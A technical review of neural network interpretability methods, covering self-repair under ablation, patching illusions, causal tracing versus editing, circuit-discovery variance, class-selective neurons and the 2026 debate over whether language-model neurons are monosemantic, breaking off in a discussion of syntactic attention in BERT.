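In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer without going through later layers. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output should also disrupt later layers.

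Later layers compensated for the ablation, though usually only in part. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, and several later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, didn't cause this, because the model was trained without it.

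Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour, called self-repair, in several model families. The repair was imperfect and varied from prompt to prompt. They identified more than one mechanism, including a rescaling step before the output and a few neurons that stop counteracting a signal once it is removed.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that parts that compensate for damage behave the same way before and after it, although the term "self-repair" suggests that they take on a new function. Suppose part *a* contributes 3 to the answer, and a later part *b* contributes 2 − 2*a*/3. In the intact model, *b* contributes 0. When *a* is set to 0, *b* contributes 2, so the total falls only from 3 to 2. A true backup that contributes 2 − 2*a* when *a* is below 1, and nothing otherwise, gives the same result. Deleting *a* therefore doesn't distinguish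 them, but setting it to 1.5 does, because the original *b* then contributes 1 and the backup still contributes 0.

Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. They first found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the verdict. They then changed these neurons' activations in steps and measured how other neurons and weight directions responded. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, they fitted a straight line:

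E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the contribution to the verdict, "own" is the part of E that doesn't depend on the altered neurons, and γ is the slope. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions that the altered neurons could affect. Of these 68, 52 had negative slopes, meaning they counteracted the altered neurons. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the responses at other values with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

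This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these directions, but weaker evidence for a general law. Many smooth curves look straight over a short range, and the responses levelled off beyond λ = −1. Ahmad and colleagues also chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of directions that counteract the signal may not apply elsewhere. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line.

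Ablating a model's parts one at a time can miss those that matter only when others are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, where researchers had already identified eight backup heads for the indirect object task. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone barely separated the backups from the other heads (AUROC 0.60). Ranking them by how much that effect grew after three primary heads were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94. However, the researcher has to know which heads to remove first, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 487,344 possible sets of three.

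### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A patch can also change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem, which arises when researchers patch a single direction in activation space instead of a whole head or layer.

In the three-unit network from the first section, for example, units a, b and c all equal x, and the output is the sign of a + b + 0c. If we add a unit d that is always 0 and has an output weight of 4, the sum is still 2x. Changing c can't affect the output because its weight is 0, although c carries x. Changing d can affect the output, even though d carries no information about x.

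Suppose a researcher patches the direction v = (c + d)/√2, which runs equally along c and d. On the original input, the activation along v is x/√2, and on the opposite input it is −x/√2. Swapping one for the other subtracts x from both units, so c becomes 0 and d becomes −x. The sum is now

2x + 4(−x) = −2x.

This is what the network would compute on the opposite input, so the patch has the largest normalised effect possible. A researcher could conclude that the network carries x along v, when it relies on a and b. Patching c and d separately exposes the error. Changing c has no effect, and patching d changes nothing because d is 0 on both inputs.

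Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in the indirect object task and in factual recall. They also described a patched direction that they considered genuine, and they didn't reject the method. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion. A test based on that definition would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They also argued that the cases in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

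Part of this dispute is about which changes should count. Setting d to −x changes the output, so the network can respond to d. But d never takes that value on the inputs tested, so it plays no part in how the network produces its outputs for them. Anyone claiming that a model uses a direction therefore needs to state the range of values tested. If d varied on other inputs, the same pathway would be part of the normal mechanism for those inputs.

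### Locating a fact and editing it

Causal tracing applies patching to factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model could no longer recall the fact. They then restored the original activations one place at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. Restoring MLP activations in the middle layers had an especially large effect, and they edited weights there to change the model's output about the subject.

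Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the tracing results justify this choice in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well they could replace the fact by editing that layer. The tracing results gave practically no information about which layer was best to edit. The choice of layer predicted editing success far better than where tracing had located the fact.

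A simple model shows how both results can be true. Suppose the score for Paris over Rome is the sum of the contributions of eight layers:

s = u₁ + u₂ + … + u₈

Layer 5 contributes 4 to the score and the other layers contribute 0. If noise removes the 4, restoring layer 5 recovers the whole score and restoring any other layer recovers nothing, so tracing correctly identifies layer 5 as the source of the answer. But all eight layers are equally good places to edit, because adding −8 to any one layer's contribution for this prompt changes the score to −4 and makes the model answer Rome.

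Hase and colleagues therefore refute the inference that the best place to change a fact is where tracing finds it, but not the claim that restoring a traced activation restores the answer. The inference had helped motivate the editing method, so the result matters in practice. Hase and colleagues also tried several other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. Tracing helped predict success for only one kind, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite the noise. That task is close to what tracing itself measures, and even there the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

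Dormant pathways may also help explain the mismatch. Makelov and colleagues linked the illusion they described to the type of weight edit that Meng and colleagues used. Such an edit could activate a usually dormant pathway and so succeed at a layer that doesn't normally supply the fact.

### Are heads that are active together a circuit?

Interventions are especially useful for checking metrics based on correlation. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) tested the idea that heads that tend to be active together form a circuit. For each head, Xu recorded the largest share of attention it gave to any one token in each of 2,000 examples. The head's state s was +1 if this share was above its median and −1 otherwise. Xu then fitted an Ising model, which predicts each head's state from all the others:

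log[P(sᵢ = +1) / P(sᵢ = −1)] = 2Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ + 2hᵢ

Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly heads i and j are linked after accounting for the other heads, and hᵢ is a constant for head i. Xu grouped strongly linked heads, chose one group for each test, set its outputs to zero and compared the damage with that from five random sets of the same size. Xu calls this a closure test. The procedure wasn't fully automatic, because Xu selected the groups partly using labels from an earlier study of these heads.

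Two of the models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, are dense, meaning that every input passes through all of their weights. The third, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. The table gives the change in prediction loss and the change in the logit of the correct token. A positive change in loss means worse predictions.

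| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change in loss, random heads | Change in correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, natural, same routing group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |
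| OLMoE, natural, other text | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +0.24 |

All four groups in the dense models passed Xu's test, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. On the artificial text, OLMo predicted the right token only 1% of the time before any ablation, so it could barely do the task to begin with. The evidence is clearest for OLMo on natural text, where ablation reduced accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%. Its loss was 36 standard deviations above the random average, but that figure is so large mainly because the five random sets gave very similar results. With only five sets, the rank-based test used earlier for random networks could not give a p-value below 1/6.

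Xu found no meaningful groups in OLMoE when clustering across all the natural text. Xu then divided the examples into four sets according to which experts the router favoured. In one set, the groups of heads matched the earlier labels about three standard deviations better than groups from random divisions of the text did, and none of the ten random divisions matched as well. By the usual statistical standard, the clustering had found real structure. But removing the chosen heads lowered the loss, and lowered it more on other text than on the text where Xu had found the group.

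Xu recommends the correct token's logit as the main measure, but it can mislead. The loss on one example is

log Σₜ exp(zₜ) − z_correct,

where zₜ is the logit of token t. Adding the same number to every logit changes z_correct but leaves every probability the same. For Pythia on natural text, the correct logit fell by 3.00 while the loss rose by only 0.05, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95. Xu suggests that later layers rebuilt much of what the heads had contributed. A general fall in the logits would explain the numbers equally well. The drop in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that these heads mattered. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the average logit first.

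The same problem affects the OLMoE result. In the routing group where Xu found the heads, removing them lowered the correct logit. Xu describes this as a change in the wrong direction, but it counts as damage under Xu's own criteria. Accuracy in that group fell by 1.7 points, about as much as when random heads were removed. The lower loss after removal is the better reason to reject the claim that these heads help the model on this text. Removing the heads changes the model's output, so the model does use them, but their strong correlation did not show whether they helped. Xu also warns that zero ablation may affect a mixture-of-experts model unusually strongly, and tested only one such model.

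Xu found that a head's attention pattern could also be misleading. Early in Pythia's training, certain heads already attended strongly to the previous token, but removing them lowered the loss. At an early OLMo checkpoint, removing heads that would later attend to the first token lowered accuracy, even though they didn't attend to it yet.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

The result of even a well-designed intervention may fit several explanations. Suppose a network adds three numbers, p, q and r, and a researcher thinks that one layer holds the partial sum p + q. To test this, the researcher uses a flexible function to translate between the layer's activations and the value of p + q. The function could set the sum to 5 by reading p and q separately and replacing them with values that add up to 5. The network would then give the answer expected for a partial sum of 5. Because the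 function does the addition, the test would pass even if the network actually computes q + r first and adds p later.

Causal tests that use a flexible translation function have the same problem as flexible probes. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that these tests can match a network to almost any algorithm if the translation function is unrestricted. Méloux and colleagues note that this applies even to random networks. In their earlier study, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), exhaustive searches of very small networks found several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. Limiting the function to simple forms, such as linear ones, reduces the problem but requires an assumption about how the network stores information.

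Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this matters using GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. He varied the discovery method, the kind of ablation, the evaluation metric and other settings, taking every option from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. He used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how many components it contained.

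Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, which covered 41.1% of the circuits, was that the behaviour came mainly from early layers. The second most common, which covered 28.5%, was that it came mainly from late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections that appeared in either. Using the same evaluation metric throughout lowered the disagreement to 59.4%. Comparing only circuits of the same size, and only on which layers mattered most, lowered it to 27.1%.

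These figures partly reflect poor circuits. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest ones answered about half the prompts correctly. A careful analyst would probably reject many of them. Miller and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the settings measure different things, so their results needn't agree. Still, circuits of 1,000 connections disagreed about 51% of the time, so small circuits can't explain all of the disagreement. When Mahale held size fixed, the circuits were also more consistent than random ones, with 27.5% disagreement compared with 42.3%, so they do contain information about the model. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had not run a planned replication on Pythia-160M when publishing it.

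*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) kept the method fixed and resampled the data. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56, which is what two circuits of 100 connections each would have if they shared 72. Circuits were less stable in larger models. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method whose circuits are more consistent than those from a widely used alternative and about as faithful. It also reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate different circuits, so combining templates may produce a circuit that describes none of them well.

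A method can also become more stable by leaving out uncertain parts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for image classifiers and reports an average overlap of 0.973 between runs with different random seeds. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats circuit discovery with different analyst settings and records how often each connection appears, to identify connections that depend on a particular setting. The paper tests this only on short factual prompts in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

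Some conclusions hold even when the exact circuit varies with the examples used to find it. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits to build edits that reduce toxic or sycophantic output in Gemma-2-2B. Across two draws of the examples, the circuits' connections overlapped by 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, but the edits pointed in nearly the same directions and changed behaviour by similar amounts. This supports a claim about what the edits do, but not that the model depends on one particular set of connections.

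Nearly all of the disagreement in Mahale's study came from choices that the analyst has to make and defend, so making results more consistent across random draws would do little to reduce it. Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, lowered the disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%.

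## Do networks need neurons that respond to a single concept?

Changing part of a trained model cannot show whether training had to produce that part. This limit applies to neurons that respond mainly to one kind of input, which researchers often find in trained networks. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained only to predict text. A researcher can name such a neuron and mistake the name for an explanation of what the network does. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested whether image classifiers need these neurons by training networks to have less selective ones.

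### The class selectivity index

An image classifier of the kind they used slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations. Leavitt and Morcos treat each grid as one unit. They average its activations over the grid, and then over all the images in each class. The class selectivity index is

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If a unit averages 6 for dogs and 2 for the other classes, its index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 if every class produces the same average and 1 if only one class activates the unit.

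A unit can have a low index and still be informative. Suppose three units work like the digits of a binary number, so that each has an activation of 1 for four of eight classes and 0 for the other four. Each class produces a different pattern, so the three units together identify it perfectly. But each unit's index is only (1 − 3/7)/(1 + 3/7) = 0.4.

Class selectivity is also narrower than responding to a single concept. A unit that detects only wheels would be active for cars, lorries and bicycles. If those are three of ten classes and activate the unit equally, its class selectivity index is 0.64 rather than the maximum of 1, even though it responds to a single concept.

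### Conflicting ablation results

Researchers had already tested whether selective neurons matter by removing them. Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that selectivity in image classifiers was either unrelated or negatively related to how well a network generalised. Amjad and colleagues got the same result that year when they removed one unit at a time, but removing units cumulatively suggested that selectivity helps. This may be because the remaining units can compensate for the loss of one unit but not of many.

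The results also depended on whether accuracy was measured overall or for each class. Zhou and colleagues (2018) found that removing a selective unit lowered accuracy for particular classes, though not always the class the unit preferred, and raised it for others. With ten equally common classes, if accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on dogs and rose by 1 point on each of the other classes, overall accuracy would not change.

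Some studies measured a different kind of selectivity. Ukita (2018) found that removing units selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. In language models, Dalvi and colleagues (2019) reported the same for units selective for linguistic features. But Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found mixed effects when they removed a language model's sentiment neuron.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the studies may conflict because they relied on ablating single units. Even if the studies had agreed, they could not have shown whether networks have to learn selective units. A network that loses a lot of accuracy when a unit is ablated might have learned another solution if the unit had never been there, and a unit that can be removed with little loss might still have mattered earlier in training.

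### Training against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos added a term for selectivity to the training objective:

loss = prediction error − βS

The prediction error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. S is the selectivity index, averaged first over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with more units don't count for more. The coefficient β (α in the paper, but unrelated to the weight metric α) is the only setting. A negative β penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. At β = −1, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss.

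They left out the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective. For each value of β, they trained 20 networks from different random seeds. They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR10, which has ten.

| Network | Reduction in selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.6-fold (0.35 to 0.22) | +2.0 points (51.6% to 53.6%) |
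| ResNet18 | 3-fold (0.35 to 0.12) | None detected |
| ResNet20 | About 2.5-fold | None detected |
| ResNet20 | About 20-fold | About −2 points |
| VGG16 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 10-fold | About −1 point |

ResNet18 improved at every tested value of β from −0.1 to −2.5. Its accuracy began to drop only when average selectivity fell to about 0.10 or below. The other two networks did not improve, so the title's claim that selectivity is harmful rests on one combination of network and dataset. The evidence that networks can do without most of their selectivity is stronger, because it comes from all three networks.

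### Did the selectivity move elsewhere?

The regulariser only measures single units, so a network could satisfy it by spreading the same selectivity over combinations of units. Suppose there are two classes, and unit p is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, while unit q is 0 for cats and 1 for dogs. Both have a selectivity index of 1. Now replace them with u = 3p + 2q and v = 2p + 3q. Unit u averages 3 for cats and 2 for dogs, which gives an index of 0.2, and v has the same index. But the next layer can recover p exactly by computing (3u − 2v)/5, so the network still has the same information about class.

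Leavitt and Morcos tested for this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of units in two networks that correlate most strongly. Reversible mixing, like that which turned p and q into u and v, does not change the resulting distance between networks. If the regulariser had caused only such mixing, regularised networks should be about as far from ordinary networks as from each other. They were further from ordinary networks than from each other at every setting in ResNet20, and at all but the weakest in ResNet18.

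The CCA result shows that the activations changed in some way other than mixing, but it does not show that they became less selective. Leavitt and Morcos tested this more directly by searching for the rotation of each layer's activations that gave the highest selectivity index. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, which is good evidence that the regulariser had not simply hidden the selectivity.

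It fell much less near the output, and in the last two convolutional layers the maximum was similar at all strengths of the regulariser. This makes sense because the output layer has to tell the classes apart using what those layers provide. The networks could still do without selective units through much of their depth.

Adding a constant to a unit's activation is an even simpler way to lower the index. If the unit is always active, adding 10 changes averages of 6 and 2 to 16 and 12, which lowers the index from 0.5 to 0.14. The next layer can then subtract the 10. Added constants don't affect either check, so they cannot be the whole explanation, but they could account for part of the reduction in the index.

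### Rewarding selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos also trained networks with a positive β. ResNet18's accuracy fell significantly even at the weakest setting, and was about 25% at β = 5. ResNet20's accuracy fell faster. Some of its units stopped responding, but further analysis ruled this out as the cause of the drop. Most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs after accuracy had dropped, so the networks had not become selective by keeping most units silent on most images.

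The collapse at β = 5 is not very surprising. At that setting, raising S from 0.35 to 0.70 would lower the loss by 1.75, as much as making the correct class nearly six times as probable. Training would therefore increase selectivity even if that made classification much worse. The harm at the weakest setting is more informative because the reward for selectivity was small.

Comparing the two signs of β suggests that reducing selectivity contributed to ResNet18's gain. Many regularisers improve accuracy on new images by making training data harder to memorise. If the gain had come only from an effect like this, rewarding selectivity should have helped too. Instead, at a strength of 2.0, the networks trained against selectivity were 6 points more accurate than those trained for it.

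Making neurons more specialised doesn't always make a network worse. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) made neurons more monosemantic, meaning that each corresponded to a single feature of the input, without increasing the loss. They did this by changing which of several equally good solutions training found. Their models were tiny, and the paper studied features rather than classes. Rewarding class selectivity could work against single-feature neurons, since a wheel detector would score higher if it responded to cars but not to lorries or bicycles.

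### What the retrained networks prove

One network that performs well without a property is enough to prove that the task can be learned to that standard without it. An ordinary network may still use the property. Retraining the three-unit network with a and b at zero restored full accuracy through c, but the original network relied on a and b.

Poor performance is harder to interpret. The network may have needed the property, or the regulariser may have made training harder. Without the regulariser, ResNet18 took about 35 passes through the data to reach 95% of its best accuracy, but with moderate values of β it took up to 51. A useful control would be a regulariser that changes the training objective by a similar amount but targets an unrelated property.

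Leavitt and Morcos's main result holds whether or not there were side effects, because their networks did well regardless. The result does depend on the task, and they tested only convolutional image classifiers. They also kept β constant during training in nearly all of their experiments, so they could not tell whether selectivity mattered more at one stage than at another.

### Selective neurons early in training

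Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Morcos and Leavitt, followed this up in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). They measured selectivity throughout the training of ResNet-50, a larger network, on the full ImageNet dataset. Selectivity rose sharply in all layers during the first epoch, or pass through the data. Over the next three to five epochs, it fell and then levelled off in the early and middle layers, but it stayed high in the last group of layers.

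They removed units at different points in training, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with that of removing units in random order. In most of the early and middle layers, removing selective units did more damage in the first epochs than later, but removing random units did even more damage at every stage. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

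Ranadive and colleagues then used the regulariser to train networks against selectivity. Networks regularised from the start ended up significantly worse than ordinary ones, while those regularised from epoch 5 onwards performed about as well. They concluded that selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a finished network are left over from a period when they helped it learn. Ablating neurons in the finished network could not have revealed this, because they had already made their main contribution.

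This seems to conflict with the 2020 results, where suppressing selectivity from the start improved ResNet18. The networks and datasets were different, so selectivity may help with learning ImageNet but not Tiny ImageNet. Alternatively, early training may be easily disrupted. Ranadive and colleagues cite work by Achille and colleagues (2018) in which corrupted labels early in training did lasting damage. Any strong regulariser might do the same, and only a control regulariser applied over the same epochs could separate the two explanations. Even if a control ruled out general disruption, the result would show that early selectivity helps this network learn well, but not that the network needs it to learn.

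The reason selective neurons would help is also uncertain. Ranadive and colleagues used CKA to compare layers and found that early and late layers had very similar activations at first. They speculate that the network was nearly linear and learned crude shortcuts. The similarity is weak evidence of near-linearity because CKA is biased towards dominant features.

### Do neurons in language models have one main job?

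For language models, the debate reopened in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company. Many researchers had given up on single neurons because so many looked polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, which also motivated sparse autoencoders. Cammarata argues that most of these neurons respond to related things and that researchers had missed the connection.

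Cammarata's best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image model with a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, he helped make this neuron famous as a case of unrelated concepts sharing a unit. He now describes it as a detector of V shapes, which can be tested by checking how the neuron responds to other images. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports that a 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

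In other cases, it is less clear whether a neuron responds to a single concept. Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalization" for the way a neuron adds related responses as it develops. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The steps make sense in order, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably say it responds to two different things.

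### The audit of Qwen3-32B

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

A pole is best read as one end of a neuron's range. In these models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the neuron adds that activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations therefore push the output in opposite directions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's companion paper, also separates a neuron's positive and negative extremes.

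Counting each end of a neuron as a separate pole affects the result. A neuron that responded to ships at one end and to legal contracts at the other would count as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles had one main job and the two ends of a neuron were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main job at each end, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

The audit judged whether each pole had one job, based on the contexts in which it was active. Cammarata says the answer depends on the layer, how many weak activations are included and what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In sets he examined more closely, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, but these were small samples of strong activations, and "not an arbitrary mixture" is an easier standard to meet than "one main job".

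The judging tool also made mistakes. It labelled some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations as unrelated when the neuron was responding to "boat" coming next, because the tool used only the preceding words. Cammarata says that apparent failures nearly always turn out this way when he looks at them in depth. But rechecking only the failures can raise the score and never lower it. Suppose the tool passes 90 of 100 poles, with five wrongly passed and five wrongly failed. Correcting only the wrong failures would give 95, although the true number is 90.

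In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an earlier model, were interpretable. As Hindustan Times reports, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 points either way, and GPT-2 XL's weights had not changed, so the difference comes from the tools and the criterion. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), makes a related point about the larger gap between 1.7% and 90%, which is not a like-for-like comparison.

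### Objections to the audit

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, also rejected the essay's conclusions. Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University, noted that the findings had not been peer reviewed.

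Researchers disagree about when a neuron has a single meaning, and *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists several of the standards they use. The neuron might respond to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play a single causal role or resist being split into smaller parts. A neuron can meet one of these standards and fail another, so "90% have one main job" could be true if the standard is responding to coherent inputs but false if it is playing a single causal role.

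*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both in the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and as the name of the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs look unrelated, but its contribution to the output is the same. An automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention John.

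Nanda's other concern is that understanding part of what a neuron does would not guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could have an entirely different role when it is active together with another neuron. Each of the three binary units, for example, has a simple description, but none identifies the class alone. The neurons nobody understands also matter if the goal is a guarantee, since 3% of a million poles is 30,000.

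### Which claim does the audit support?

The audit supports the claim that information is readable, since someone can often tell what a text is about when a pole is strongly active on it. It doesn't show that a pole is active whenever its topic appears. A neuron that is active only on texts about the *Titanic* may be inactive on many of them. The 90% figure also needs a random baseline, because latents from random networks can be easy to describe. The same judge should rate both neurons and random directions in Qwen's activation space, without knowing which are which.

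Tigges and colleagues tested whether a model uses its neurons in the way the neurons' descriptions suggest by intervening in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations in each forward pass raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations, which makes it more reasonable to concentrate on them, but it does not show that the descriptions of those activations are right.

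In another experiment by Tigges and colleagues, an AI model used a neuron's description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the predictions recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating it. This result applies to strong activations, and it is better evidence of use than any score for how coherent the inputs look. The descriptions also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text. Texts about the *Titanic* are easy to tell from random ones, and a vague description such as "ships" might do almost as well. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

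Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons contribute to the output and tested their hypotheses partly by switching neurons off. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. It usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so an individual neuron with a clear function is not usually necessary at test time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that chosen neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Like steering along a probe's direction, this shows that the neurons can control the output, but it doesn't show how the unaltered model uses them.

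A more demanding test of one pole would remove its activation both on texts that match its description and on closely related texts that do not. For the *Titanic* neuron, this should worsen predictions about the *Titanic* but barely change predictions about other ships. Removing other neurons with similar activations would show whether the effect is specific to this one.

None of these tests could show that language models need neurons that respond to a single concept to learn. To test this, researchers would have to train small language models with a penalty on such neurons and compare how well the models predict text. They could adapt the class selectivity index by replacing image classes with topics, and apply the penalty from the start of training in some models and only later in others.

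## Does a structure in the finished model explain how an ability was learned?

A striking structure in a trained network may be left over from an earlier stage of training, although researchers often assume that it does something useful. Class-selective neurons in the early layers of some image classifiers seem to be leftovers of this kind. Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) argues that it is hard to tell a useful analysis of such a structure from a pleasing story without studying how the structure developed.

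### What training history can add

Saphra calls methods that examine only the final state of a model "interpretability creationism." She compares structures in networks to the traits of living things. Some traits, like the human tailbone, have lost their original function, and others, like junk DNA, are side effects of evolution. A trait may also depend on an earlier one, as complex eyes depend on light sensing, or two traits may compete, as when an animal with a strong sense of smell relies less on vision.

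Saphra gives an example from her own work, in which her coauthors trained text classifiers from many random seeds and the finished models fell into clusters that generalised differently. Some runs might have become trapped in the worse cluster, or that cluster might have been an earlier stage that slow runs had not yet left. The finished models were consistent with both explanations. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, so runs could get stuck, although some models did move to the better cluster.

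Training history is arguably irrelevant to how the finished model computes, since two models with identical weights give identical outputs however they were trained. Saphra partly agrees. She says researchers can make simple claims from a finished model alone, for instance that a neuron is active when some property is present.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which Saphra co-wrote, suggests a harder case for the reply. A structure could lose its function but remain so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage. For example, suppose a network should output x, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and answers with the sign of x + 5p − 5q, where units p and q both always equal 1. The two units cancel out. Deleting only p leaves x − 5, so the network always answers −1 and its accuracy falls to 50%. This ablation would make the pair look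 essential, even though the network doesn't need it.

But deleting p and q together changes nothing, and a researcher can discover this without any training history. So the reply still holds as a claim about how the finished model computes, though the history may help a researcher guess which parts to delete together.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues tested whether one structure in BERT was necessary for learning, a question that can't be answered from the finished model alone. For each word in a text, each of BERT's attention heads assigns weights to the words in the text, and these weights add up to 1. Some heads specialise in one grammatical relation. In "builds ugly nests", one head might link "ugly" to "nests" while another links "nests" to "builds". Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

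To score it, they compare the attention weights with a grammatical analysis in which each word has a parent, the word it modifies or depends on. A head's guess at the parent of word i is the word j with the largest value of

max(αᵢⱼ, αⱼᵢ),

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j. For each grammatical relation, they keep the head whose guesses are right most often. The score, called the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), is the share of all words whose parent the chosen heads guess correctly. Suppose a text has 100 adjectives and 100 direct objects. If the best head for adjectives is right 80 times and the best head for objects is right 60 times, the UAS over these two relations is 140/200, or 70%.

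Choosing the best of many heads raises this score a little by chance. Words linked by grammar also tend to be close together and to occur together often, as in Saphra's example "football match", so a head could score well without representing grammar itself.

Chen and colleagues measured grammatical ability separately, using the BLiMP benchmark. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". For each sentence, they hid one word at a time and added up the log probabilities BERT gave the hidden words. BERT gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher total, so guessing would score 50%.

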